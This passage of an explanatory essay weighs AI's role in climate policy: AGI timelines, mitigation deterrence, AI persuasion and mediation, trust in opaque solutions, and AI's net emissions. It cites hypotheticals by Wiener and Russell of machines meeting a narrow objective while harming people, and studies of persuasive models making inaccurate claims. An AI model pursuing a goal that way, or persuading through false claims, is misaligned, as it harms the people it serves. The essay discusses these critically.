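He calls these futures stylised, and the figure depends on how long the wait lasts. If emissions fell in a straight line to zero over 25 years, the total would equal 12.5 years of present emissions. Waiting ten years and then cutting at the same pace would bring it to 22.5 years' worth, or 1.8 times as much. If AI then cut emissions to zero in ten years instead of 25, the total would still be 15 years' worth, or 1.2 times as much, because the wait would add more emissions than the faster decline avoided. A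 total more than four times as large would need a delay of decades.

The machine might also arrive late. In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) argue that companies have no sound basis for expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do any intellectual work that people can. They are answering a paper in which Alan Chan and others predict that machines will do all AI research by 2028 and then improve themselves rapidly. They reply that progress could stall for lack of better hardware, better data or a new discovery about the mind. They add that if people don't know how to build a machine more intelligent than themselves, there is little reason to think that the machines they build will know.

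This shows that the date is uncertain. Engineers have often made things work before anyone could explain them, so it does not support their further claim that any rational estimate of the danger from AGI should be minuscule. But their conclusion about the climate depends only on the date being uncertain. They cite a United Nations estimate that the world is heading for up to 2.8°C of warming by 2100, and say that emissions must fall by 18% before the end of the decade for even a slim chance of avoiding catastrophe. If AGI arrived in 2029, there would be about a year left to make that cut.

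They also say that the race to build AGI could bring a tipping point closer. Data centre emissions would hardly do this directly, since ten years at the level the IEA projects for 2035 would total 3.5 Gt and warm the planet by less than 0.002°C. The race could matter much more if it slowed the rest of the work on climate change.

Researchers call this effect mitigation deterrence. People cut emissions less, or later, because they expect some other technology to deal with the problem. Duncan McLaren and Nils Markusson traced its history in *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets* (2020), dividing climate politics since the 1980s into five phases, each with its own kind of target and favoured technologies, from nuclear power to carbon removal. In their account, modellers include a promised technology in their scenarios, which makes a target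 look reachable with smaller cuts today. Governments then adopt the target and make the smaller cuts. When the technology falls short, a new kind of target and a new promise cover the gap, while the old promise often stays in the models.

Carbon capture, which takes CO2 from a chimney and stores it underground, fits the pattern. In 2009 the IEA published a plan for 100 large projects by 2020. By 2020 about 26 commercial projects were running, and many sold their CO2 to oil companies, which pumped it into old wells to force out more oil. Meanwhile, energy companies in Britain and elsewhere proposed new coal plants on the grounds that carbon capture could be added later.

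It is hard to tell from a history like this whether the promise of new technology caused delay or was an excuse for it. A government that did not want to cut emissions would have delayed anyway and pointed to whatever technology was in fashion. Experiments can separate the two, at least for ordinary people, but their results conflict. Campbell-Arvai and colleagues found in 2017 that Americans who read about carbon removal felt less threatened by climate change, which weakened their support for cutting emissions. In a study published in 2016, Merk and colleagues told some German participants about solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, and then let all participants spend money on offsetting emissions. The informed group spent more than the others, perhaps because the idea alarmed them.

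Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on promises about AI, or to have shown that a government weakened a climate policy because of them. Schmidt's remark that the world will miss its goals anyway expresses the attitude that critics fear, but he does not set climate policy. Dotson says that supporters use these promises to justify new gas plants, pipelines and delays in closing coal plants, but he does not measure how often the promises changed a decision. Utilities might approve the same plants simply because data centre operators want electricity and will pay for it.

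*Will the Data Center Boom Make the Climate Go Bust* (2026) describes utilities building gas plants to meet forecast demand from AI, though some of that demand may never materialise. The article also calls the investment boom a huge misdirection of money that could have gone into clean energy. This assumes that the investors would otherwise have funded clean energy, but many of them want returns that a wind farm rarely offers.

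A researcher could test the charge by having some voters or officials read Altman's prediction and others read a neutral text about AI, then asking both groups about a carbon tax. A more telling test would be to search cabinet papers and regulators' decisions for cases in which officials cited a future AI breakthrough as a reason for delay.

### Whether AI could change people's minds

If the obstacle is will, AI might affect that too. The public may already be more willing than politicians think. *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (Andre and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of about 130,000 people in 125 countries. Some 69% said they would give 1% of their income every month to fight global warming, but on average people guessed that only 43% of their compatriots would. It is easy to say this to an interviewer, and many would probably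 give less if they had to pay. Still, the gap between the two figures shows that people lack information about each other's willingness, which counts against Friedman's neat division between information and willpower.

Language models can change opinions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues, 707 in all, with one of 19 models and rate their agreement with a statement before and after. The model that the researchers had tuned hardest to persuade moved people by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of ordinary conversations remained. Many of the same researchers reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI persuaded people better than champion debaters did and was nearly three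 times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money, which is closer to accepting a tax than rating a statement is.

Such a machine could get round people's judgment. The 2025 experiment gives this worry some weight, because the models persuaded mainly by packing their replies with factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. About 30% of the most persuasive model's claims were inaccurate. A campaigner could insist on a model that makes only true claims, and could fairly add that advertisers have never asked voters to reason carefully. But no listener can check twenty claims in a few minutes, so people would have to take even an accurate model's claims on trust. The technique also doesn't favour climate action, since an oil company could use the same model to oppose it.

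AI might do better as a mediator, because a mediator does not need to choose the conclusion. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a question of British public policy. The system drafted several statements for the whole group, predicted how each member would rank them, and chose the one that won a simulated vote. The members then criticised that statement, and the system wrote a new version.

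More than 5,000 people took part in the experiments. They preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The human mediators were ordinary participants, though, so the experiments did not test the system against professionals. The groups also had nothing at stake, and it is easier for five strangers to endorse a statement about energy than to reach an agreement in which one of them loses a job at a coal plant.

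Dotson objects to letting language models design climate policy because he fears that officials would hide behind a machine's apparent authority and dismiss the public's concerns. His objection also applies to a mediator, but less strongly if members can see the draft, criticise it and refuse to sign. A government that had already made its decision and used the system to announce a consensus would be doing what Dotson fears.

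## Must people understand the solutions they adopt?

Dotson, who fears that officials would hide behind a machine's authority, assumes that people should be able to follow the reasons for a policy. People rarely expect the same of a technology, and few passengers, for example, can explain why an aircraft stays up.

Writers who want more caution with AI's answers give four main reasons. An answer that nobody understands might stop working without warning, or meet its target in a way that nobody wanted. A government might have no right to impose it on people who can't follow the reasoning behind it. And understanding may be worth having for its own sake. Philosophers who defend relying on opaque systems have mostly replied to the worry about errors, so each side leaves much of the other's case unanswered.

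### Answers that stop working

The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain (2019), in *Intellectual Debt*, compared using an unexplained answer to taking out a loan. People get the benefit at once and put off finding out why the answer is right. Machine learning lets them use far more unexplained answers than before. He likened its answers to those of a Magic 8-Ball, a fortune-telling toy, except that they seem to be consistently right.

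People who know why something works also know what it depends on, so they can notice when those conditions change instead of finding out when it fails. One of Zittrain's examples is a toy turtle that MIT students painted so that Google's image software misclassified it as a rifle from every angle. The software's high accuracy on ordinary pictures had not revealed this weakness. The students were deliberately trying to fool the software. That kind of attack isn't a concern with cement, but someone may well try it on the software that runs a power grid.

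He also worried about what happens when many such systems interact. In 2011 a biologist noticed that two Amazon sellers were asking $1.7 million and $2.1 million for the same used book about flies. Each day, one seller set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at 1.27059 times the first's. Together the two rules raised the prices by about 27% a day. Simple rules caused this loop, but a loop between opaque systems would be harder to find. The number of possible pairs also grows quickly, from 45 with 10 systems to 4,950 with 100.

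Zittrain wanted people to record where they had relied on unexplained answers, so that researchers could explain the riskiest ones first. He did not want people to stop using such answers, and he thought only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked.

Andrews (2025) argues in *The Immortal Science of ML* that machine learning can't give answers without theory, because it needs concepts or theory before it can learn anything from data. For instance, someone who trains a model on cement has to decide which properties matter. This is a fair point, but someone can know which properties to measure without knowing why a particular mix will crack.

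People may also fail to notice that they don't understand a solution. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, cite a study in which people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon rated their own understanding of it more highly, although they had learned nothing about how it worked. Messeri and Crockett expect the same mistake from scientists whose AI models make accurate predictions. These scientists may believe they can explain what they can only predict, and so have little reason to look for an explanation.

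They also fear that whole fields will drift towards the questions that AI handles well and mistake those for the only questions. In climate research, this could mean many papers on battery materials and few on why a town rejects a wind farm. There is less evidence for this second fear, since it is a forecast about institutions. Still, research tools have had such effects before. When online studies became popular, social scientists relied more on what people said about their behaviour and less on observing it.

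### Targets met in the wrong way

A solution can do exactly what people asked for and still ruin them. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) imagined a bottle factory programmed to maximize output. By the time the owner learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier, a huge stock of unsold bottles has bankrupted him.

In Wiener's day, programs could already beat their own programmers at draughts after 10 to 20 hours of practice. He thought people might be able to understand any machine in the end, but perhaps only years after it had finished its task. If people cannot step in once a machine has started, he wrote, they had better be sure its purpose is the one they want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". In a passage from *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), reprinted in The Marginalian (2019), he compared such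 a machine to magic, because people have to ask it the right questions in advance without fully understanding how it will answer.

In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) gives an example closer to climate policy. People ask a future AI to reverse the ocean acidification caused by dissolved CO2. It develops a catalyst (a substance that speeds up a chemical reaction) that quickly restores the water, but the reaction also uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air, and people slowly suffocate. *Nine Things You Should Know About AI* recounts a later version in which participants at a future climate summit take the danger of narrow goals into account, but the oxygen is still used up.

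The chemistry is fanciful, since a quarter of the air's oxygen weighs about 300,000 Gt, more than a hundred times as much as the oxygen in all the CO2 that people have emitted since 1850. Russell uses the story to illustrate how a machine pursues its objective even when that harms something people forgot to include. A machine clever enough to invent the catalyst would probably know that people need to breathe, but it would not try to preserve the oxygen unless something in its objective made it do so. Today's language models usually fill in such unstated conditions because they learned from text by people who take them for granted. Nobody yet knows how far this would carry over to a much more capable system.

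People could prevent the disaster without knowing how the machine found the catalyst, because a chemist who could write out the reaction would see that it consumes oxygen. A trial in a sealed tank would also reveal the loss of oxygen, but only if somebody thought to measure it. Understanding has an advantage over testing here, because a person who knows how a solution works can notice an effect that nobody thought to test for.

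### Decisions that people cannot question

A government might have no right to impose a policy even if it is harmless and effective. The philosopher John Danaher (2016) made this argument in *The Threat of Algocracy* about "algocracy", a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and limit how people can take part in them. He argued that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by making both harder.

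Secrecy is a separate complaint, because a government could publish all its code and still leave citizens unable to follow its decisions. Danaher compares them to workers in some Amazon warehouses, where software assigns each item to whichever shelf has room. The workers know that this saves space, but they can't find anything without the software.

Danaher argues that if people are moral equals, those bound by a decision must be able to examine and challenge the factors behind it, though they need not follow every calculation. He therefore thinks it is not enough for citizens to know, for instance, that a tax algorithm picks out likely evaders.

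He thinks legitimacy depends on both the results of a decision and how people reach it, so he weighs the loss of understanding against the benefits of algorithms, and does not conclude that governments should reject them. Algorithms can catch tax evaders whom officials would miss and help electricity grids use more renewable power. With careful design, they might also treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do.

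Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to a breach of the government's duties or the public's rights. He doubts that algorithms have such duties in the relevant sense, so he also doubts that the standards for human rulers apply to them. But in any realistic climate policy, a minister or a parliament would adopt the machine's plan and would still owe people reasons for adopting it.

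### Judgment that people should keep

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, objected to handing over certain decisions even if a machine could make them well. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's statements into questions. He was dismayed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that what computers ought to do matters more than what they can do. He thought that deciding how to treat people takes judgment that comes from living a human life, and that calculation could not replace it.

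Weizenbaum also criticised the engineer Jay Forrester, whose computer models were the basis for *The Limits to Growth* (1972), an early warning about pollution and scarce resources. Forrester had told Congress that the human mind was not suited to interpreting social systems, and that until recently people could rely only on contemplation, discussion, argument and guesswork. Weizenbaum thought this dismissed most of what philosophers and statesmen had ever thought about how to live together.

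This argument is about judgment, and it applies to a climate solution only if working out why something is true is also a part of life that people should keep. Many scientists would agree that it is, but a family whose home floods every winter could fairly ask why it should wait for them to understand the solution. Adopting a solution also doesn't stop anyone from studying it. Vane explained how aspirin works after people had been taking it for 70 years. People would lose something only if they stopped looking for explanations or became unable to find them.

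Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, propose that machines find patterns and explore options, while people set the goals and make the decisions that depend on values. If people kept to this division, it would answer much of Weizenbaum's objection.

### The case for relying on what works

People who refused to act without understanding could hardly act at all. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig wrote that he believed smoking caused lung cancer, although he did not have the evidence himself. Scientists also rely on evidence they don't have. Hardwig described a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have personally vouched for every part of it. If knowing something requires having all the evidence oneself, none of the 99 knew that the result they reported was true.

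Hardwig concluded that people can have good reason to believe something because an expert has good reason to believe it, and that insisting on thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational. Climate policy already depends on this kind of trust. Few voters who support net zero have worked through the evidence for the estimate that every 1,000 Gt of CO2 emitted causes 0.45°C of warming, and no scientist has mastered every part of a modern climate model.

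But Hardwig's chain of trust leads back to people who have the evidence, even if it is spread among many of them. With an opaque machine, the chain may end with somebody who can report only that the machine has usually been right. Later philosophers have argued that such a track record can be enough to justify trust.

Alex John London, an ethicist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors should not automatically choose an explainable AI system over a more accurate one that is harder to explain. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for more than half a century, and researchers still aren't sure why it works. London thinks medical knowledge is often like this. He wanted researchers to test each system on the specific task doctors would use it for, and doctors to use it only for that task.

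A convincing explanation can also lead people to adopt a harmful solution. In the 1980s doctors knew that heart attack survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, so they prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The drugs did suppress them, but the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which compared two of the drugs with a placebo, found that they increased deaths. In its 1989 results, 7.7% of the patients on the drugs had died, compared with 3.0% of those on the placebo.

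Juan Durán and Nico Formanek made a more general argument in *Grounds for Trust* (2018), which concerns computer simulations. On their account, people are justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that is right most of the time, even if nobody can follow the process. They name four kinds of evidence that a simulation meets this standard:

- tests of the program itself and of its results against the world
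- checks that the results hold up when the model or its assumptions change
- the past successes and failures of similar simulations
- the knowledge of experts in the field

People don't need to follow every step, but they need a lot of other evidence. The argument applies better to a physics simulation than to a neural network. Experts usually build known equations into a simulation, whereas a network may have learned its rules from data, which leaves the experts less to contribute.

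Human experts can't always explain their judgments either. An experienced grid engineer may sense that a plan will fail without being able to say why, or may later give a reason that had little to do with her decision. If people accept her judgment because of her record, it seems inconsistent to reject a machine with a better record. However, she shares most of their unstated goals, including staying alive, and a machine may not.

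Together, these arguments are good reasons not to reject a well-tested solution merely because nobody can explain it. They are a weaker answer to Wiener, because a process can reliably achieve the wrong goal, and they were never meant to show what a government may impose on its citizens.

### A cement recipe and a coal timetable

Suppose an AI proposes a recipe for low-carbon cement. Making ordinary cement releases a lot of CO2, both from the limestone that is heated and from the fuel burned to heat it. The new recipe needs far less limestone, but nobody can explain why it hardens so well. Or suppose another AI gives a government a closing date for every coal plant in the country, and nobody can trace the reasons for those dates.

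Engineers can make thousands of samples of the cement and crush them after 28 days, the usual age for a strength test, but a building has to stand for much longer. In 1974 the roof over a school swimming pool in Stepney, London, collapsed. Its beams contained high-alumina cement, which manufacturers liked because it gained most of its strength within a day. In warm, damp conditions the crystals in this cement slowly change into a denser form, which leaves the concrete porous and weaker. Chemists had known of the change for decades, but engineers had thought they could keep it under control. Because chemists understood the change, surveyors could check warm, damp buildings first, which they would not have known to do with an unexplained cement.

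Engineers can't wait fifty years for a test result, so they speed up ageing, for example by keeping samples hot. This works only if heat speeds up the process that would damage a real building. To know whether it does, engineers need some idea of what that process is. People therefore can't fully verify in advance that the recipe will last unless they partly understand it.

People don't need a complete theory of a solution before they adopt it, and waiting for one would be expensive. Cement production emits roughly 2.5 Gt of CO2 a year. If an AI's recipe for cement could halve that at once, waiting ten years to use it would add 12.5 Gt, which would warm the planet by about 0.006°C and, at $190 a tonne, do more than $2 trillion of damage. Builders could start by using the cement in pavements and garden walls, where a failure would hurt few people.

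Wiener's worry about goals applies to the cement in a small way. A machine told to minimise CO2 per tonne might rely on fly ash, a waste product of coal plants that many cement makers already use. The recipe would meet its target, but the ash would run short as the coal plants closed. Anyone in the trade who read the ingredients would notice the problem.

Using the cement recipe raises few concerns about legitimacy, as long as a public body sets the safety standard and builders can buy a different cement. Weizenbaum's argument is a reason for chemists to study the recipe, but not much of a reason for anyone to refuse it.

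All four arguments apply to the coal timetable, and Germany's experience shows how errors could arise. In January 2019 a government commission recommended that the country stop burning coal for power by 2038 at the latest, partly by replacing it with gas. When Russia cut gas supplies in 2022, Germany temporarily brought some coal plants back. Everyone could see that the plan had relied on a steady gas supply. If the dates had come from an opaque machine, officials would still have known that gas was short, but they might not have known which dates depended on it.

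A machine told to cut national emissions cheaply might close the country's power plants and import coal power from a neighbouring country. Even if it doesn't, the order in which it closes plants depends on what it counts as a cost. Suppose closing plant A would avoid 5 million tonnes of CO2 a year at a cost of €200 million, or €40 a tonne. Closing plant B would avoid 4 million tonnes for €180 million, or €45 a tonne. The machine would close A first. But A may be the only large employer in its town. If the government counts the harm to the town as €50 million a year, closing A costs €50 a tonne, and B should close first. Better data could improve the estimate of the harm, but how much weight to give the town's losses against everyone else's bills is a political choice.

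The timetable would also force miners to give up their jobs and owners their plants. On Danaher's view, they could demand more than an assurance that the plan was the best one. They would need to know that the order depended on the €50 million, so that they could dispute it. In Germany, 27 of the commission's 28 voting members backed its compromise, which included €40 billion for coal regions. A machine might have proposed the same dates and sum, but the members had bargained over them, which helped make the result acceptable. What a country owes a mining town is also the kind of question Weizenbaum wanted people to decide for themselves.

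Still, the government could use the timetable without trusting the machine. Officials could treat it as they would a consultant's suggestion, test it with their own planning models and write their own case for the dates. If their only defense of a date is that the machine chose it, they should change the date.

### Who has to understand

Only a few experts need to know what is in the cement, how it ages and what would make it fail, as long as they don't all work for the company that sells it. Everyone else can rely on them, as Hardwig recommends.

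Relying on experts is less satisfactory for the timetable. Danaher says that many machine learning researchers call a system interpretable if trained colleagues can interpret it, but he thinks politics requires more. If only specialists can follow a decision, citizens have exchanged rule by algorithm for rule by experts. Danaher modelled his argument on one by the philosopher David Estlund, who held that superior knowledge does not by itself give experts the right to rule.

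Making every citizen study the electricity system would be just as unreasonable. Britain's climate law offers a workable arrangement. Since 2008, an independent committee of experts has recommended limits on the country's emissions and published its analysis. Ministers then propose limits for Parliament to vote on, and must explain any departure from the committee's advice. Few members of Parliament could rebuild the committee's models, but they can understand the assumptions about home heating or flying behind a limit, and ask other experts whether those assumptions are sensible.

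For a coal timetable, independent experts would need to understand the calculation, and the elected body would need to understand its main assumptions and who would lose from the timetable. The people who lose would need reasons they could challenge before someone with the power to change the decision.

This arrangement works only if the experts can disagree. If they all relied on the same AI, their agreement would be weak evidence that they were right, because they could all be repeating the same mistake. Messeri and Crockett's worry about a narrowing of science therefore matters for politics too, because a parliament that wants a second opinion needs somebody who used a different method to reach it.

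### Whether a good record covers a case without precedent

Even if experts find no fault in an AI's plan and the AI has an excellent record, people disagree about whether that record is a reason to trust the AI with something nobody has done before.

Wiener saw the difficulty in machines that might one day fight a nuclear war. They could not learn from real nuclear wars, because humanity would probably be gone before they had enough practice. They would have to learn from war games, and if the rules for winning a game differed from what the country wanted, a machine might win on points even if the country did not survive. Russell says that for superintelligent systems with a global impact, there are "no simulators and no do-overs".

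Even many earlier successes are weaker evidence than they seem. If a process has worked every time in *n* independent trials, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at the 95% confidence level. After 3,000 sound beams, engineers can be fairly sure that fewer than one in 1,000 will fail. After 20 successful national timetables, the failure rate could still be about 14%. Both figures assume that the next case is like the earlier ones, which is what people dispute when a case is new.

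The same process can also have a good record under one description and no record under another. An AI that has planned 200 regional grids well has a good record at planning grids, but none at closing a country's coal industry. Philosophers call this the generality problem. It complicates Durán and Formanek's approach, because people have to choose how to describe a process before they can say how reliable it is.

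An experiment on weather models gives both sides some support. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained an AI model on data from which they had removed all strong cyclones (categories 3 to 5). The model could not forecast category 5 storms accurately. But when they removed strong storms from only one ocean region, the model forecast such storms there with some skill, apparently because it had learned from similar ones elsewhere.

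Theory can help people predict conditions they have never measured. In *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (2020), Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections, made between 1970 and 2007, with the temperatures that followed. Ten were consistent with the measured temperatures, and the number rose to 14 when the researchers allowed for the modellers' wrong guesses about emissions and other influences on the climate. The world had become warmer than at any time since measurements began, but the modellers had good reason to expect the same physics to apply.

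A defender of opaque systems can reply that people trust physics because it has succeeded in one new situation after another, and that an AI could earn trust in the same way. This seems right in principle, but the AI would have to succeed repeatedly in cases unlike its training data, not just achieve a high average score on familiar ones.

Coal closures have some precedent, since Britain shut its last coal plant in September 2024. A government can also close two plants first, see how the closures affect the grid and the towns, and revise the dates for the rest. It could not test full-scale solar geoengineering this way, because small trials would reveal little about its effect on rainfall around the world.

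## Does AI cut more emissions than it causes?

AI already runs in power stations, offices and data centres, so its effect on emissions should be easier to establish than that of a solar geoengineering plan, which has no track record. The case for using AI against climate change assumes that it will greatly reduce emissions overall, but researchers who have tried to work out the balance disagree about whether it reduces them at all.

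*Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) estimated that in 2035 AI could prevent at least twice as much greenhouse gas as data centres emit. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) calculated that AI would add 0.1°C to 0.8°C to global warming by 2100 if climate policy stayed weak. The two papers disagree mainly because they counted different things.

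### What there is to count

If a delivery company uses AI to plan its routes, the computing emissions come from powering the data centre that runs the program, constructing it and making its chips. The vans then take shorter routes and burn perhaps 5% less diesel, which is a direct effect of the application. Because deliveries are cheaper, customers order more, the company buys more vans, and its owners have more money to spend. If the same thing happens in many industries, AI makes the whole economy grow, and a larger economy usually uses more energy.

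Ye and colleagues take this division into computing, applications and growth from a 2022 review by Lynn Kaack and others. Most estimates cover only computing and applications. In *Will AI accelerate or delay the race to net-zero emissions?* (2024), Luers, Koomey and colleagues asked researchers to build scenarios of how AI might help or harm the climate as it changed the economy. In *The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), Sterman and Turliuk proposed a way to count computing, applications and growth.

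| Estimate | Computing | Applications | Growth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA (2025) | Electricity only | Existing uses, if they spread widely | Left out | Savings four times data-centre emissions in 2035 |
| Stern and colleagues | Electricity only | Power, food and road vehicles | Left out | Savings 2 to 13 times data-centre emissions in 2035 |
| Sterman and Turliuk | Counted | Counted | Counted | Growth could matter more than AI's own emissions |
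| Ye and colleagues | Electricity and manufacturing | At most 10% of emissions | Counted | 0.1°C to 0.8°C of extra warming by 2100 |

These results are compatible. AI applications could prevent several times the emissions that data centres produce, and the world could still end up warmer because the economic growth AI brought had raised emissions elsewhere.

### What data centres emit and what existing uses could save

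The IEA's 2025 report attributes about 180 million tonnes (Mt) of CO2 a year, or 0.5% of the world's emissions from burning fuel, to the electricity that data centres use. That total covers everything data centres do. *AI and the Net-Zero Journey* (2025), a review that draws on work at the oil company Shell, cites estimates that AI accounts for only 10% to 20% of data centres' electricity, though the share is rising quickly. However, the 180 Mt leaves out emissions from backup generators and from manufacturing the equipment.

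In its 2026 report, the IEA expects data centres to use about 950 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2030, around 3% of the world's total and nearly double the 485 TWh they used in 2025. Their emissions would grow more slowly, taking about ten years to double to 350 Mt in 2035, because power stations are getting cleaner.

This demand has grown despite gains in efficiency. The energy AI needs per task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. If the energy per task fell exactly tenfold, these data centres did the equivalent of 15 times as much work. People used AI more, and more often for energy-intensive tasks such as generating videos and long chains of reasoning.

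The IEA's 2025 report estimates that existing AI applications could save 1,400 Mt of CO2 in 2035. For instance, better control of heating and cooling can save around 10% of the energy in a building that already has a management system, and a better fuel mix can make a cement plant more than 2% more efficient. The total saving would be four times the data centre emissions in the agency's central projection, so it would still match those emissions if adoption reached only a quarter of the assumed level.

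But the 1,400 Mt cut depends on wide adoption, for which the IEA sees "no momentum". The agency warns that without wide adoption, the effect could be marginal even in 2035. Data centres will produce emissions whether or not building managers install the software.

The 2026 report puts the possible energy savings at more than 13 exajoules by 2035, or about 3,600 TWh. This is nearly four times the electricity that data centres are likely to use in 2030. The report also estimates for the first time how much AI-driven economic growth would raise energy demand. The increase is 1% to 4% in 2035, depending on how widely people adopt AI. It is fairly small because the IEA expects most of the growth in services and in rich countries, where an extra dollar of output needs relatively little energy.

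Even so, if emissions rose in line with energy demand, a 1% increase would add 0.35 Gt to today's 35 Gt, as much as all data centres are likely to emit in 2035. A 4% increase would add 1.4 Gt and cancel the entire saving from widespread adoption of AI. The IEA does not combine its estimates in this way, and the calculation is crude because a cleaner energy supply would shrink both figures. But it shows that the IEA's work gives little support to a confident claim that AI will cut emissions overall. In the IEA's analysis, energy policy and technology affect demand far more than AI-driven growth does.

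### Savings in power, food and road transport

Stern and colleagues projected a much larger saving than the IEA did, partly because they included products that most people don't buy yet. They examined electricity, meat and dairy, and light road vehicles, which together cause nearly half of the world's emissions, and estimated how much AI could speed up the switch to cleaner alternatives by 2035.

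New products often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the market fills. The researchers drew such a curve for each sector from the history of similar technologies. They then rated how affordable, appealing and easy to get each clean alternative was, using five colours from dark red to dark green. Each combination of ratings gave a score that corresponded to a point on the curve. To estimate AI's effect, they judged which ratings AI would improve, read the new market share off the curve, and compared it with the share they expected if governments kept their announced climate pledges.

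The estimate for meat and dairy assumes that AI would help find alternative proteins with a better taste and texture. These proteins would then have 18% to 33% of the market in 2035, instead of 8% to 14%. In a more ambitious scenario, AI also makes them as cheap as ordinary meat and dairy in every category, and their share reaches 27% to 50%. Emissions would fall by 0.9 to 3.0 GtCO2e a year.

Solar and wind power are already cheap and popular, so for electricity the researchers instead assumed that AI could get up to 20% more power out of the same plants, mainly through better grid management, which would save 1.8 GtCO2e. For road vehicles they assumed more car-sharing, cheaper batteries and better-placed chargers, which would save 0.5 to 0.6 GtCO2e. The total is 3.2 to 5.4 GtCO2e a year.

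They compared this with the 0.4 to 1.6 GtCO2e they expect all data centres to emit in 2035 for all uses, including climate work. The top of that range is probably too high, because they did not account for power getting cleaner over time within each scenario, and the IEA's later projections fall in the lower part of the range.

Food accounts for 28% of the low estimate of savings and 56% of the high one, so it matters how much of the food saving is due to AI. The researchers assumed, without measuring it, that AI can make a plant-based burger taste better or cost less, and calculated what would follow. AI may well find a promising protein, but a company still has to build factories, get approval from food regulators and persuade people to change what they eat. If a burger became cheap because of bigger factories or a subsidy, AI would deserve only part of the credit. Customers may resist,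 since American shops sold less plant-based meat in 2024 than in 2021.

The electricity estimate also looks too high. AI can't increase the amount of sunlight, so better grid management helps mainly by reducing the output that operators throw away when the grid can't take it. In most large markets, that is currently only a few per cent. The waste will probably grow as countries build more solar and wind, so AI might be able to save more by 2035, but 20% is a lot to expect.

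With no food saving, the total would still be at least 2.3 GtCO2e, above even the highest estimate for data centres. If the electricity saving were also halved, the total would be about 1.4 GtCO2e, which is below the highest estimate but four times the IEA's figure for 2035. So the researchers' conclusion that applications could save more than computing emits is fairly robust, provided that people use the applications. The World Economic Forum's *What is AI's role in the climate transition* (2025), which gives the same range for data centres, similarly calls AI's net effect "overwhelmingly positive" as long as people deliberately apply AI to low-carbon technology.

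Other researchers can't easily test the ratings behind these numbers because the data are not open. Systemiq, the company where several of the authors work, holds the data.

### How people use up the savings

Stern and colleagues left out rebound effects, and therefore also what AI does for high-emitting activities. A rebound effect is extra use of something because it has become cheaper or more efficient, which can cancel some or all of the saving.

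If driverless cars used 10% less energy per kilometre, but people travelled 15% further in them because they could sleep or work on the way, total energy use would rise by 3.5% (0.90 × 1.15 = 1.035). The IEA similarly warns that passengers might leave buses and trains for driverless cars.

An indirect rebound occurs when a technology saves people money and they spend it on something else that causes emissions. MIT Sloan's *Can AI’s climate benefits outweigh its costs?* gives Sterman's example of electric cars, which can save a household thousands of dollars a year on fuel and maintenance. If the household spends that money on flights, some of the climate benefit is lost.

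In a 2021 review of energy efficiency studies, Paul Brockway and colleagues concluded that economy-wide rebound may wipe out more than half of the expected savings. If half the savings disappeared, the estimate by Stern and colleagues would fall to between 1.6 and 2.7 GtCO2e, and the low end would only equal their highest figure for data centres. This is a rough correction, because rebound is weaker when people replace a dirty product with a clean one at the same price. Stern and colleagues point out that rebound can be useful, for example if the energy AI frees up is used to capture carbon. That is possible, but somebody would have to pay for the carbon capture, while people will travel more without any encouragement.

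*From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (2025) argues that AI's effect on the climate depends on business incentives, government policy and social habits as well as on efficiency. According to *Digitalisation and AI impacts on long-term climate targets*, people generally use the gains from digital technology to save time rather than energy, and digital tools will also help producers pump more oil if markets reward it. Burning oil releases around 12 Gt of CO2 a year. If AI caused the world to burn 1% more oil, the extra 0.12 Gt would equal a third of what data centres are likely to emit in 2035.

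Stern is uneasy about leaving AI to the market. In an LSE statement about the study, he said companies may have weaker commercial reasons to use AI for climate purposes than to influence what people buy. An estimate that includes AI in recycling plants and on power grids but not in advertising will tend to be too favourable.

### What happens when AI makes the economy grow

Ye and colleagues tried to count everything at once. They started from the 2023 version of DICE, the model that William Nordhaus first built. In DICE, an imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, investment and cutting emissions, so as to make people as well off as possible over time. The researchers let the planner invest in AI as well. In their version, AI does five things:

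- It speeds up productivity growth, but by less and less, because new ideas get harder to find.
- It automates work, so companies rely more on machines and less on people.
- It emits greenhouse gas, and more per dollar of equipment than the rest of the economy does.
- It reduces emissions elsewhere through its applications.
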